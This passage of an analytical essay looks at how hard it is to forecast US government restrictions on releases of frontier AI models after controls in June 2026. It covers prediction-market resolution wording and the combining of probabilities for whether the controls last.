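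In November, FutureSearch gave a 92% chance that a model of Mythos's class would be on general sale on 21 May 2027, with a 5–6% risk that a government restriction would prevent it. This forecast covers only that one day. The June controls lasted 18 days. If another 18-day suspension began at a random time in the six months before the deadline, it would have about a one in ten chance of covering 21 May. The risk of another suspension at some point could therefore be much higher than 6%. A release to Americans alone would also count as general sale, so customers in Canada, for example, could still lack access.

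### Why the policy is hard to predict

Very few people made the June decision, and no model of US politics could have predicted details such as whether someone answered a phone call. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what his researchers had found. The order reached Anthropic the next afternoon, after the NSA and the National Cyber Director had looked at the matter. According to Kalshi's account, Jassy had reportedly tried to call Dario Amodei first, but Amodei didn't pick up.

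The officials' demands changed just as quickly. At the G7 summit on 16 and 17 June they wanted safeguards close to "jailbreak-proof", according to FutureSearch, but by 18 June they accepted that no model could meet that standard. A day later President Trump said that Anthropic was not a threat to national security, "not now, but a week ago, maybe". Officials were also reportedly happier with the talks after Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown instead of Amodei. When only a handful of people decide, their moods and relationships can affect the rules, and outsiders learn about these late, if at all.

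Forecasters usually have rules to work from, but this framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner noted, and its thresholds are classified. Even an outsider who knew exactly how well a new model could hack couldn't say whether it would need a review. Secrecy also makes forecasts hard to score. If officials quietly stopped reviewing models next month, the public release dates might look the same.

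A single incident can also overturn months of steady policy. Participants in an earlier Metaculus workshop thought meaningful US action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but more likely if an AI incident occurred first. A weakness found by researchers was enough to prompt the June directive, even though nobody had reported an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an incident big enough to change the policy is 5% a month. The chance of at least one is then 46% over a year and 71% over two. Forecasters can therefore safely assume that little will change in the next month, but not that the policy will stay the same until 2028.

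Most incidents would push policy towards tighter limits, at least at first. But if a hospital suffered because it couldn't get the best defensive model, that might push policy towards looser ones.

Forecasters can also misjudge how fast AI will improve. Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with the results and found the median forecast close on most tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because the June order covers models based on their cyber ability.

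Even a good forecast of what models can do is little help in predicting policy. Someone who foresaw exactly what this year's models could do might still have had no idea how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would react to them.

Faster progress could also push the rules in either direction. It gives officials stronger models to worry about, but it also soon puts last year's dangerous abilities into models anyone can download.

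### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI policy can affect what happens, because officials and executives read them and may act on them. A company that expects a long review can shorten it by sending its model to the testers early. Investors who expect a restriction to end soon may put less pressure on the government to end it.

Warnings about AI can have this effect too, and people disagreed in June about whether they had. Some opponents of regulation blamed the new controls on people who had spent years warning about dangerous models. One critic, Matjaž Leonardis, summed up the complaint by asking why people who had tried to make government control legitimate now opposed it. Mowshowitz replied that this was like blaming the first people who warned about Covid-19 for the lockdowns. He thought officials were reacting to the models' hacking ability, and reacted badly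 because nobody had prepared.

He is probably right that the abilities mattered more than the warnings, since the tests of Mythos Preview would have alarmed security officials anyway. But the warnings may have affected which response officials thought of first, and there is no way to test what would have happened in June without them.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes deliberately tying regulation to forecasts. AI systems with read-only access to developers' code, training runs and research notes would estimate the probability of specific disasters over periods from one month to a year, such as the probability of a biological disaster if a developer deployed a particular model. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation.

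This could catch a danger before testers or the public saw it, but it would also make the most important forecasts almost impossible to check. If the system gave a 10% chance of disaster after deployment and the government then blocked the model, nobody would learn whether 10% was right. A developer might reasonably object to losing a product because of a forecast that nobody could check.

### What would count as a reversal

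People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the government has reversed its restrictions. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew its directive, while GPT-5.6 was available only to about 20 organisations approved by the White House, according to Steptoe. Two days later, Chatham House called the withdrawal a "policy reversal" in an article that also covered the new limits on OpenAI.

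| Possible meaning of "reversed" | True on 30 June? | True in early December? |
|---|---|---|
| The government has withdrawn the June directive | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary customers can buy a version of every leading US model | No, Fable 5 was offline and GPT-5.6 was in preview | Yes |
| Officials have stopped reviewing new models | No | No public sign of it |
| Every new model goes to all customers at once | No | No, Mythos 5.2 requires approval |

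By December, someone who had predicted in June that the limits would be reversed could cite the first two rows as evidence, and someone who had predicted that they would last could cite the other two.

Prediction markets have to settle such disputes in advance, and their rules show how much the meanings can differ. Suppose Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back in June for American citizens only. Under the Polymarket rules that Orrery reproduces, the model would have been "restored for US customers", because those rules disregarded limits by nationality. On Manifold, the same release wouldn't have counted as restoring public access. It also wouldn't have counted as ending the foreign ban, because the rules in Struct's *US government rescinds Claude Fable 5 foreigner ban by…?* (2026) required renewed public access for at least some foreigners.

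The standard for Mythos 5 was even easier to meet. Under the rules in Struct (2026), the model counted as "restored" as soon as one American partner that had lost access got it back. That happened on 26 June, when most of the world still had no access.

Contract wording cost some traders money in September. On 1 September Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on sale to subscribers and offered Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to vetted US organisations. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) describes the effect on two Kalshi contracts. One paid out because it covered any new public model of Mythos's class, including those with the Fable name. The other stayed open because it required a public model named Mythos. Its year-end price ranged from 13 to 39 cents within an hour of the announcement, as traders read first the headline and then the terms of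 access.

A useful forecast about the restrictions therefore needs a date, a group of customers and a test that outsiders can apply. For example, it could address whether ordinary American customers will wait more than 14 days longer than the first partners for OpenAI's best new model in 2027. Outsiders could check this from the release dates, but the dates would not show any secret review before the partners got access.

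### Combining the probabilities

Suppose the government's control over releases lasts through 2028 only if three conditions hold: American models stay better at hacking than anything attackers can download, the White House still wants a say in releases, and developers cooperate. If the conditions are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds wouldn't change the odds of the others, we can multiply their probabilities to get the chance that all three hold.

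If each condition has a probability of 0.5, the chance that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%. If each has a probability of 0.8, the chance is about 51%. So two people who disagree only moderately about each condition can make very different forecasts, with one thinking lasting control very unlikely and the other thinking it slightly more likely than not.

The conditions affect one another. A serious attack using an American model would make the White House want more control and make it harder for developers to refuse. If open-weight models caught up with the restricted ones, officials would have less to protect and developers would have a stronger case for selling their models freely.

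Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious attack, and that each condition has a probability of 0.8 if the attack happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Each condition still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the chance that all three hold is the average of 51% and just under 1%, or 26%, about twice the earlier answer.

The conditions can also work against each other. For example, the more the White House demands, the less willing developers may be to cooperate. Someone who gives each of the three conditions a 50% chance, but doesn't know how they are linked, can conclude only that the chance of all three is between 0% and 50%. With an 80% chance for each, the range is 40% to 80%.

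Lasting restrictions may not need all three conditions. A law, the voluntary framework or the companies' own customer lists could each keep some limits in place without the other two. If each had an independent 50% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one would last would be 88%. The same three probabilities can therefore give 13% if a forecaster means the government's present control over releases, or 88% if the forecaster means any limit at all.
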